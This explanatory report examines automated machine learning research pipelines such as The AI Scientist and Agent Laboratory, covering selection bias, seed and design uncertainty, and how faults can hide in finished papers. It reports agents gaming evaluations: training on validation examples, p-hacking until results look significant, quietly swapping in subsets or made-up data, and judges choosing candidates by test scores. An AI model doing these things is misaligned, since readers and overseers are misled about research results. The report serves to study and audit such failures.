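# Human judgement and hidden uncertainty in automated machine learning research

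## What are the stages of machine learning research, and what does automating one involve?

Automated machine learning research uses AI systems to carry out some or all of the steps of a study in machine learning, the field that builds programs that learn from data. Machine learning is better suited to automation than most sciences because its experiments usually happen entirely on a computer, so a system that can write and run code can run the experiments. By 2026, several systems could take a study from an idea to a finished manuscript. How far to rely on the manuscript depends on which steps the system handled well and which needed a person.

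In this report, a *pipeline* is the sequence of steps that takes a study from a question to a reported claim, and each step is a *stage*. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own actions within a task. Most current agents combine a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text, with tools such as a code editor and a search engine. A *run* is one execution of an experiment.

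### One small study, stage by stage

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether method A, a new way of training an image classifier, beats the usual way, method B. Her question is incomplete until she specifies which images to use, how to measure performance, and how much computing time to allow. She reads the literature to find out whether somebody has already answered it and which version of B is strongest. That version is her *baseline*, the method she compares A against. She then designs the experiment by deciding which comparisons to run and what outcome would count against A. Next, she picks the data and a *metric*, the number used to rank the methods. Here it is accuracy, the share of images that a method labels correctly.

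She divides the data into three parts. Each method learns from the training set. She uses the *validation set* to choose between options, mainly values of the *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate that the training procedure does not learn. She uses the *test set* only once, at the end, to measure the chosen method. If she adjusts A after seeing the test score and then tests it again, the test set becomes a second validation set and no longer provides an independent measurement.

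The next stages are writing the code and running it. Training involves chance because the model starts from random values and processes the examples in random order. A *random seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, so running the same code with the same seed gives nearly the same result, while changing the seed gives a somewhat different one. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) treats the seed as part of the algorithm, to be reported with the score. Analysis turns the logs into a comparison with a margin of error. Interpretation means explaining why one method scored higher and saying where else the result would hold. Writing, review and the decision to publish follow.

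Every one of these stages mixes three sorts of work. Some of it is repetition. Some of it is a *rule check*, a test that fixed code applies the same way every time. The rest is *judgement*, a decision for which no agreed rule gives the answer. For the study of A and B the division looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Repetition | Rule check | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Producing many candidate questions | Does the question name a dataset, a metric and a baseline? | Is the answer worth having? |
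| Literature | Searching databases, collecting abstracts | Does every cited paper exist? | Has earlier work already settled this? |
| Design | Listing the combinations of settings to run | Do A and B get the same tuning budget? | Could this experiment show that A does not work? |
| Data and metric | Downloading, cleaning, splitting | Does any test image also occur in the training set? | Does accuracy on these images stand for what the question asks? |
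| Code | Writing and debugging | Does the code run and pass its tests? | Does it implement the method in the design? |
| Execution | Training with many seeds | Did every run finish and reach the log? | Is a strange result a bug or a finding? |
| Analysis | Computing averages and intervals | Do the reported numbers match the log? | Which comparison answers the question? |
| Interpretation | Listing possible explanations | Does "improvement" match the direction of the change? | Which explanation do the results support? |
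| Writing | Formatting, plotting, filling in references | Is the paper within the page limit, with all its figures? | How strongly to state the claim |
| Review | Going through a checklist | Are the required sections present? | Is the argument sound? |
| Decision to publish | Filing the submission | Have the earlier checks passed? | Should other people build on this? |

Work can move from one column to another. A careful colleague might once have thought to ask whether test images had leaked into the training set. Now a few lines of code can check for this every time, though someone still has to think of the problem first. "Automating a stage" can therefore mean that a machine takes over the repetition, that fixed code does the checking, or that an agent makes the judgement as well. A team that wants to keep a judgement for itself can add a *human gate*, a point where the pipeline stops until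 a person approves, changes or rejects the work.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose method A labels 91% of 1,000 test images correctly and method B labels 90%, a gap of ten images. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) models the noise in such scores with a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. If a method is right with probability p and its errors are independent, its measured accuracy on n examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.95 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between A and B. With 10,000 images it falls to 0.3 points. The difference between the two scores usually varies less than either score alone, because A and B are tested on the same images and tend to get the same ones wrong, but a gap of ten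 images is still weak evidence that A is better.

The test set is only one source of chance. On five learning tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times, while holding everything else constant. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Varying the model's random starting values generally produced less than half as much variance, although this is what researchers commonly do when they "repeat" an experiment. Repeating the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods added, on average, about as much variance as the starting values did. The combined variation was of the same order of magnitude as the individual improvements published for these tasks. Raste and colleagues found the same ranking in other kinds of model, where the split of the data into training and test sets mattered more than randomness in training.

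All of this uncertainty arises *within one design*, and more computing reduces it. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible and accepting A as better than B only if it is likely enough to beat B in a single run. A machine can follow this procedure without supervision.

Uncertainty *about the design* is another matter. Perhaps B was a weak baseline, or the images contain a shortcut such as a watermark that gives the label away, or accuracy hides the fact that A fails on the rare class that users care about. A simple way to write down the situation is:

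observed gap = gap that would answer the question + error from the design + noise from seeds and sampling

Averaging over k seeds divides the variance of the seed noise by k, and a larger test set or repeated splits of the data reduce the sampling noise. The error from the design is the same in every repetition, so averaging does not reduce it. A hundred seeds can thus produce a very narrow interval around an estimate of the wrong quantity, and the mistake cannot be detected from the interval itself. The only way to learn about the design error is to change the design, with another dataset, another metric or a better-tuned baseline. No complete list of reasonable designs exists from which a program could draw at random, so somebody has to judge which alternatives are worth trying. Automation makes it easier to repeat experiments and get narrow intervals, but it does not by itself improve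 the choice of design.

### From a fixed search to an open one

The older form of automation, AutoML (automated machine learning), left the design to people. It began as a way to search for hyperparameters and later spread to tasks such as data cleaning and deployment (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Whither AutoML?*). Its core is an optimisation problem in which a person supplies the data, a set of allowed settings and a score, typically the error on validation data, and the software looks for the setting with the best score. The software cannot detect that the score was the wrong one to use, however sophisticated the search. The output is a trained model and does not include any claim about the world.

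Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used AutoML tools at work and concluded that human developers remained indispensable, largely because they supplied domain knowledge and handled what the tools missed. They thought complete automation was infeasible. The study is a fair guide to the work AutoML left to people, although nine of the participants came through personal connections. It is a poor guide to what later systems could do because the interviews ended in March 2020.

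Language models extended automation to choosing the research question and drawing the conclusion, neither of which AutoML had done. *The AI Scientist* (2024), a preprint released in August 2024 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, described a system that proposed its own research ideas, edited code to test them, wrote up the results and reviewed the paper. The preprint claimed the system could produce hundreds of "medium-quality papers" a week. People still provided a working code template for each topic. A second version, introduced in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), could write its own starting code.

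### The AI Scientist as a worked example

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the fullest account of the system and describes four steps.

The system starts by using a language model to build up an archive of research ideas in a field that the user names. Each idea has a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.

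Experiments come next. In the version without templates, they form a tree in which each node is one attempt with its own plan, code and results. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images detects problems in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it. Otherwise, it may refine the node. The search has four phases: a preliminary investigation, hyperparameter tuning, the main research agenda, and ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. After each phase, an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another system's output, picks the most promising node as the start of the next. Some nodes only repeat an experiment with new random seeds, so that the paper can report an average and a spread.

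In the third step, the system fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches for literature to cite in 20 rounds. An automated reviewer then scores the paper.

This pipeline takes over nearly every entry in the judgement column of the table above, most notably the choice of metric. The preprint of the same article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), lists the authors in a different order and includes a supplement. According to the supplement, the system moves on from tuning once its code beats the baseline on metrics that the language model itself defined just after generating the idea. In AutoML, by contrast, the score came from outside the search. The methods section gives a different criterion for moving on from tuning, which is stable training and successful execution on at least two datasets.

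To test the output on human reviewers, the team submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. It reported that a penalty expected to help a neural network generalise to new combinations of familiar parts did not help, and the workshop had asked for negative results. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, having decided beforehand to withdraw all three.

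The workshop had a modest bar, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. Still, Lu and colleagues can fairly say that the system produced the accepted paper's text, code and experiments without human modification.

People decided which papers the reviewers would see. For the accepted paper, the supplement records that the team kept one of 25 ideas, then one of 8 experimental attempts, then one of 24 write-ups. A second paper came from the same 25 ideas. For the third, on detecting crop pests, the team went through 136 ideas, chose suitable real-world datasets by hand, and rewrote the prompt to steer the system towards practical uses. Some of the team's checks were mechanical, such as looking for missing figures, broken citations and excess pages, and fixed code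 could have done them. But the team also judged whether an idea suited the workshop and whether an experiment faithfully reflected its hypothesis, which no fixed rule can settle.

Yamada and colleagues reply that without the filtering, the same three papers would still have existed, along with many of lower quality, at a higher total cost. This is right as a point about authorship, but the acceptance rate of one in three does not show how good a paper to expect from an unattended run of the whole pipeline, because people had already picked those three papers as the best.

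Claims about rival systems need the same care. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, "with varying levels of human input". Yamada and colleagues, who are competitors, say people wrote Carl's related-work sections and edited other sections, and that the papers went to a track with lower standards.

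The accepted paper also shows both kinds of uncertainty. The team examined its code and found that the program drew training and test examples from the same random generator without checking for duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. This is serious in a study of generalisation, because a model could answer more than half of the test from memory. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would have given the result an error bar but reproduced the fault. The three workshop reviewers scored the paper in good faith and recommended acceptance.

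An earlier paper from the template-based version failed at a different stage. A rule check would have tested whether its main numbers matched the experimental logs, and they matched exactly. But the text described an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better.

Sakana AI's next system builds some of these safeguards into the pipeline. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) concede that the loose checks in earlier versions could lead to weak validation and overfitting, where a method fits the data at hand but fails elsewhere. Their pipeline has more stages, including separate ones for drafting the task, building baselines and analysing the selected program. One program scores candidates during the search, and an optional second program scores the winner on different data, much as researchers use separate validation and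 test sets. Before the search starts, an automated judge checks that the two scoring programs are independent. During the search, each idea has a written rubric, and the system judges whether the idea meets the rubric separately from whether it raises the score.

These gates are automated, so researchers can run the system without a person at any of them, but they can also steer it. The team submitted one paper to an outside venue, the 2026 conference on artificial life (ALIFE). The system produced that paper in the steered mode, and the conference accepted it after people had checked and lightly edited the text.

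## How can choosing among many runs make chance look like a finding?

People chose the AI Scientist's accepted paper from many ideas, experiments and write-ups. A pipeline does the same without human help when it trains many variants of a method and reports the highest-scoring one. That variant is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the result is luck. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when a person or program reports a result because it came out well.

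### How much the best of N runs overstates

A model with a true accuracy of 70% would correctly label 70% of an unlimited supply of test items. On a test set of 1,000 items, its score has a binomial standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. A single score is about as likely to land above 70% as below it, and the average over many such test sets would be 70%.

Now let a pipeline produce N variants, all with a true accuracy of 70% and with independent errors. Each score is close to 70 + 1.45 × Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write Φ(z) for the probability that one draw falls below z. All N draws then fall below z with probability Φ(z)^N. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its mean is

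m(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A computer evaluates the integral easily. On average, the best variant's score overstates its accuracy by 1.45 × m(N) points:

| Variants tried (N) | m(N) | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, scores correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
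| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |

After 100 tries, this pipeline would typically report 73.6% without having improved anything. The overstatement grows slowly because m(N) stays below √(2 ln N). The first 20 variants add 2.7 points, and the next 980 add only two more. Enlarging the test set therefore reduces the overstatement more than shortening the search does. With 10,000 items, the best of 100 is 1.1 points too high instead of 3.6.

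The real overstatement is usually smaller than the third column suggests, because the variants are tested on the same items and, like methods A and B earlier, tend to get the same ones wrong. Which variant wins depends only on the items that one variant gets right and another gets wrong. Two independent variants with 70% accuracy would differ on 42% of the items (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If they differ on only 10.5%, the correlation between their scores is 0.75, and the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. Luck that the variants share can still make every score too high or too low, including the winner's, but it does not bias the scores in either direction.

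Usually some variants really are better than others. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds independent noise of 1.45 points as before. The best of 20 then scores about 3.3 points above the average, since 1.87 × √(1² + 1.45²) ≈ 3.3. On average, only about a third of that lead is real, because real differences account for 1/(1 + 2.1) of the variance in scores. The pipeline therefore reports a lead of 3.3 points for a variant that is about 1.1 points better than average. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but it is a mistake to report the same score that was used to choose it.

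### Many tests, and tests that depend on earlier ones

Significance tests have the same problem. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. One test of a useless method therefore gives a false positive 5% of the time. Twenty independent tests of useless methods give at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twenty tests uses 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%.

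This correction assumes a list of tests fixed before anyone looked at the data. An agent that improves a model step by step has no such list. It reads a score, tries a change, trains again and reads the next score, so each variant depends on the scores before it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this kind of adaptive reuse on data with 10,000 attributes and randomly chosen labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 in a *holdout set*, another name for a test set. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, kept the 500 strongest, and let them vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

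The analyst reached that figure by adding up hundreds of small chance effects, each of which had seemed to hold up on the holdout set. Picking the best of many independent classifiers could not have produced a figure that large. On 10,000 examples, the best of 10,000 classifiers that guess at random would score only about 52%.

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely but must submit each model to the algorithm, which compares the model's average score on the two sets. If the scores agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the model passed. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget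 runs out. This reveals so little about the holdout examples that the number of valid checks can grow exponentially with the number of examples, provided that the number of failed checks grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of examples.

In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. However, the settings were looser than the proof requires, and the reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to four points, which is too much to confirm a gain of one or two points. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter alternative that returns only yes or no.

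### Does the danger show up in practice?

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, apparently with little harm. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original collection procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, and attributes the drops largely to differences between the old and new images, not to overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that improvements on the old test sets also mostly carried over to the new ones. They also summarise a study by Roelofs and colleagues (2019) of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see a public ranking during the contest and a final ranking on separate data afterwards. That study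 found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that the models are similar, which lowers the inflation as in the last column of the table. Bertran, Roth and Wu propose another, that successful strategies are short. If a few words are enough to describe a strategy to a competent colleague, there are not many such strategies, so the search has effectively chosen among few options however many variants it tried. If k bits describe the choice, at most 2^k models could have resulted. With probability 1 − δ, the validation error of every one of them is then within √(ln(2 · 2^k / δ) / 2n) of its true error, where n is the size of the validation set. This bound depends on how much information from the validation set reached the final choice, not on the number of attempts.

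They tested the idea on agents. An "explorer" agent, running on a Claude Opus model from Anthropic, worked on eight tasks for up to several hundred iterations each. It saw a validation score after each attempt but never the validation examples. On all eight tasks, its validation scores stayed close to its scores on a separate holdout set. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the explorer's strategy of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). This second agent came within 5% of the explorer's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

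The results changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks, the team also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. A fresh agent given a short description could not reproduce these gains. Using that failure as a warning sign flagged all 38 of these checkpoints, along with 6 of the other 64.

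So the reassuring record of human practice seems to extend to agents that make hundreds of attempts, as long as they see only scores. But nobody in this experiment tried thousands of attempts, and the validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 items for each classification task, so noise was small compared with the gains from a better strategy. The record is much less reassuring when the claimed gain is a single point on 1,000 items. In a reanalysis of automated hyperparameter search, which Bertran, Roth and Wu cite, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also found that overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough for the search to pick settings worse than the defaults.

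Whether agents see only scores depends on how people build the pipeline. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a system with two evaluators. The agent may consult one freely but may not use the other to guide the search. The main loop in *MAGNET* (2026) uses a single evaluation set to find a model's errors, choose the next model and decide when to stop. The paper warns that this risks overfitting and recommends keeping a separate test set for the final report.

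### What error bars over seeds leave out

A clean test set removes the bias from choosing a lucky model, but neither it nor extra seeds reduce the error from the design. Suppose the gap between method A and method B has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds and 1.5 points between designs that experts would accept. With ten seeds, the standard error is 0.3/√10, or about 0.1 points, so the reported margin is ±0.2. An equally competent team using another design would typically get an answer more than a point away. If an agent tries 20 designs and reports the most favourable, the best-of-N calculation applies again, with 1.5 in place of the test noise. The reported gap would be about 2.8 points above the average over designs, but the reported margin would still be ±0.2.

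Measuring the variance between designs used to require many teams working on one dataset. In the best-known case, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 research teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

AI agents make such studies cheap. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run with four language models from 2025. The analyses used the referee data, a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and American election surveys on television news and political views. Agents given the same dataset also received the same hypothesis and the same exact definition of the quantity to estimate. An LLM judge read each transcript and passed 67% of the runs. Even among the runs that passed, estimates of the effect of television news ranged from negative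 to positive. The agents differed in which other variables they included, which regression they used, and whether they pooled survey years.

The instructions also affected the agents' conclusions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was probably false, while others were told to find the strongest possible support for it. Between these extremes, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 percentage points on the election data and by 66 on the programming trial. Telling an agent only to expect a positive or negative result had a modest effect. The LLM judge rejected over half of the runs told to find support and fewer than a quarter of the rest. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

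A more precise design narrows the spread too. When the researchers gave the agents the written specification of one human team from the referee study, the estimates clustered around that team's own result. Some variation may still remain. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models' analyses differed between runs with identical settings, though the study used only one task and did not let the models revise their code.

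How easily a prompt sways an agent also depends on the model. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reported that, in four fields, agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated an experiment of this type by Miao and colleagues (2026) on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

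Conclusions can change even when estimates are stable. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prompted two coding agents to find the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. The prompt barely changed the distribution of their estimates, but it flipped one agent's verdict on whether the hypothesis held. The other agent's verdicts changed little, but it more often used a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant, which gave it two opportunities instead of one to find support by chance.

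### Do agents p-hack?

*P-hacking* means trying analyses until one gives a significant p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues tested four agents for it on 100 simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, so every significant finding had to be false. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. The researchers asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let the agent choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time, so the two GPT agents must have searched beyond those 18 tests.

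In a companion simulation, the team ran the programs Luna had written on thousands of new datasets that contained no real effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a correct test should, so the code was not at fault. A rule check that looks for errors in such code will find nothing wrong, because the error comes from choosing the analysis after seeing the data.

Agents sometimes correct for the number of tests they ran. Sol, Sonnet and Opus did so for nearly all of their significant findings, counting a median of over 300 tests. Yet no agent gave the corrected p-value in the opening of its report for more than a quarter of its significant findings. The counts are also unreliable. In 200 runs on one dataset with the treatment shuffled at random, Sol counted anywhere from 12 to 1,252 tests. Even an accurate count would leave out the analyses that the agent would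 have tried if the data had looked different.

Gunsilius and colleagues offer a correction that does without the count and uses the fact that, unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun it with the same prompt on random subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. If it does so more often when that analysis looks favourable, the choice depended on the result. Let u be the reported p-value. Let a₁ be the rate at which the agent picks the analysis again on subsamples where its p-value is u or lower, and a₀ the rate on the rest. The corrected value is

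p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

The adjusted p-value estimates how often, if there were no effect, a p-value this low would occur among the datasets on which the agent reports this analysis. If a₁ equals a₀, the adjustment leaves the p-value unchanged. On data from a classic 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, Luna reported p = 0.025. It picked the same analysis again on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples (a₁) and 7.2% of the others (a₀), which raises the p-value to 0.043.

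On the simulated trials, the method cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, but it needed 640 reruns per dataset. With 240 reruns, it detected a true rise in employment 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. The method also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results, which rules out many projects where people and agents work together. When a team can specify the analysis beforehand, doing so takes fewer runs and is more likely to detect a real effect.

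An agent's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selecting by significance and declined to lead with the smallest p-value from "about 30 looks", yet it reported false findings on 74% of the simulated trials. These experiments used trial and survey data, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often agents report lucky training runs. But an agent doing machine learning research has similar freedom when it chooses the dataset, the metric and the baseline.

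### What a reader needs to correct the figure

To correct a reported score, a reader needs to know how many variants were scored before the choice, counting every one whose score a person or program saw, even if it failed or was abandoned. This count should come from the *trace log*, the full record of what an agent did, rather than from the agent's own summary, because Sol's counts varied widely.

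The number of runs is of little use unless readers also know the selection rule, meaning who or what made the choice, on which data, and when the search stopped. In the earlier example, if the pipeline took the best of 20 variants on a 1,000-item validation set, the reader can subtract up to 2.7 points. If it took the first variant that ran without crashing, the reader has nothing to subtract. If people picked the most interesting of 20 results, no formula applies, but the reader at least knows to wait for a replication.

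Finally, the reader needs the chosen variant's score, good or bad, on a test set that played no part in the search. That score needs no correction for the number of variants tried. Suppose the best of 20 variants scored 73% on the validation set and 70.4% on an untouched test set of the same size. Selection among equally good variants would produce a drop of about 2.6 points, so the search may have found no real improvement. A test score of 72.8% would suggest that most of the gain is real, although the test set's standard error is about 1.4 points. If the team resumes the search after a disappointing test score, the record should include that score, because it will influence what the team tries next.

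## What do finished papers from automated pipelines leave out?

Readers can correct a reported score only if they know how the pipeline produced it, and the pipeline determines how much of that history goes into the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults that a reader could easily miss: choosing convenient datasets, leaking test data into training, choosing a convenient metric, and selecting results by their test scores. They tested two open-source systems, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. Agent Laboratory carries out a person's research idea and accepts human feedback at any stage, but can also work alone.

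### An invented task

Language models learn from so much of the internet that a high score on a public benchmark may come from memory. If an agent picks a public dataset, it could also be hard to tell whether it did so because the dataset is popular or because it is easy. Luo and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours, and its label records whether the row satisfies a hidden rule. The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, for instance that the row has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red, and its first triangle comes before its first diamond. The system under test has to design a method that learns from labelled rows to predict the labels of new ones.

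Because the researchers generated the data, they could set its difficulty, add a known share of wrong labels, and work out the highest score an experiment could legitimately reach. They kept each system's default language models, except for The AI Scientist-v2's coding model, which was no longer supported and which they replaced with OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Datasets, data and metrics

For the experiment on datasets, the team made 20 versions of the task, from very easy to very hard, and gave them random five-letter names to hide their difficulty. Each version came with a reference score, supposedly the best result so far, and easier versions had higher scores. The systems had to choose four of the 20 for their evaluation. The team shuffled the list for every run and usually stopped the run once the system had chosen.

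Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random draw would produce that set about once in 4,845 tries. With the reference scores removed, the figure was still 79.6%. The AI Scientist-v2 named datasets in only about a third of its research plans. Without reference scores, it chose fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty, but the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1% when the scores were provided.

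The prompt may have contributed to this, since it asked the systems to explain how the chosen datasets matched their algorithm's strengths. But the AI Scientist-v2 received that request in both conditions and leaned towards easy datasets in only one. An easy dataset produces a high absolute score but not necessarily an impressive improvement, because its reference score is high too. A reader of the paper would see four datasets and a justification, with no sign that list order or a high reference score had determined the choice.

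To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned the rule perfectly scores about 80%. A score well above that suggests that the program used the flipped labels in training. Neither system did this in any of its 20 runs.

However, some scores exceeded the ceiling for another reason. In five of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist-v2 tested its method on a fraction of the supplied data or on data it had made up. Three of these runs reported 100% accuracy and one reported 97.5%, where the ceilings were 70% or 80%. The fifth reported 80.3% against a ceiling of 80%, which would not have made anyone suspicious. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. One scored 71% on a subset of the data, against a ceiling of 70%. The other scored an unremarkable 66% on synthetic data, which was meant to speed up prototyping, according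 to the logs. Neither of Agent Laboratory's papers mentioned the substitution, and some of the AI Scientist-v2's papers also omitted it.

The experiment on metrics required two measures that were equally reasonable but could disagree. In shape-weighted accuracy, a correct answer counts for more if the row contains more different shapes:

SWA = Σ cᵢ · correctᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and correctᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) uses the same formula but counts colours. The researchers then flipped the labels of 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA, or of those that contained all four colours, which lowers CWA more. A system that hides unfavourable results would report only the higher measure.

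Agent Laboratory did not do this. When the prompt listed SWA first, it reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten in which SWA was the less flattering measure. When the prompt listed CWA first, it reported both measures in 17 runs and only SWA in three. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 runs it reported neither and instead used something such as training loss or a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, although with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a strong tendency. An arbitrary choice of metric is still a problem for readers, because it appears in the paper as a considered one.

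### The experiment with inverted test scores

The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory both use an LLM judge to choose which experiment to build on or report, and in both systems the judge can see the test scores. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether those scores influenced the judge's choice.

They first had each system carry out complete research projects on clean data and log every attempt. From each project they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. These five formed the control set. They then copied the set and reversed the order of only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. They showed each set to the system's own judge and recorded which candidate it chose. With 20 projects and ten repetitions, each system made 200 choices from control sets and 200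 from reversed sets.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist-v2, control | AI Scientist-v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A judge that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both sets, while one that used only test scores would produce the control percentages in reverse order. The AI Scientist-v2 came closer to the second pattern, choosing the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, compared with none in the control. Agent Laboratory's judge moved less in the same direction, choosing that candidate in 10% of trials, compared with 1% in the control. A careful researcher who saw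 a model do badly in training and validation but very well on the test set would suspect a bug before reporting the result.

When test scores help to choose the winner, the score in the paper includes the best-of-N overstatement but is still labelled "test". The experiment does not measure the size of that overstatement. Validation and test scores usually agree, so in an ordinary project the judge would often have chosen the same candidate without seeing the test scores. The problem is worst when many candidates are about equally good.

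### Detecting the faults afterwards

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch these faults. For each of the four, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether it was present. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the trace logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%, because the code shows how a program splits its data.

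With logs and code, the auditor flagged 78% of the faulty projects but also 30% of the sound ones. These false flags matter more in practice than in a test where half the projects are faulty. If one paper in ten had a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag 78 out of 1,000 papers and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. It could narrow down what a person has to read, but it would not be accurate enough to reject papers on its own.

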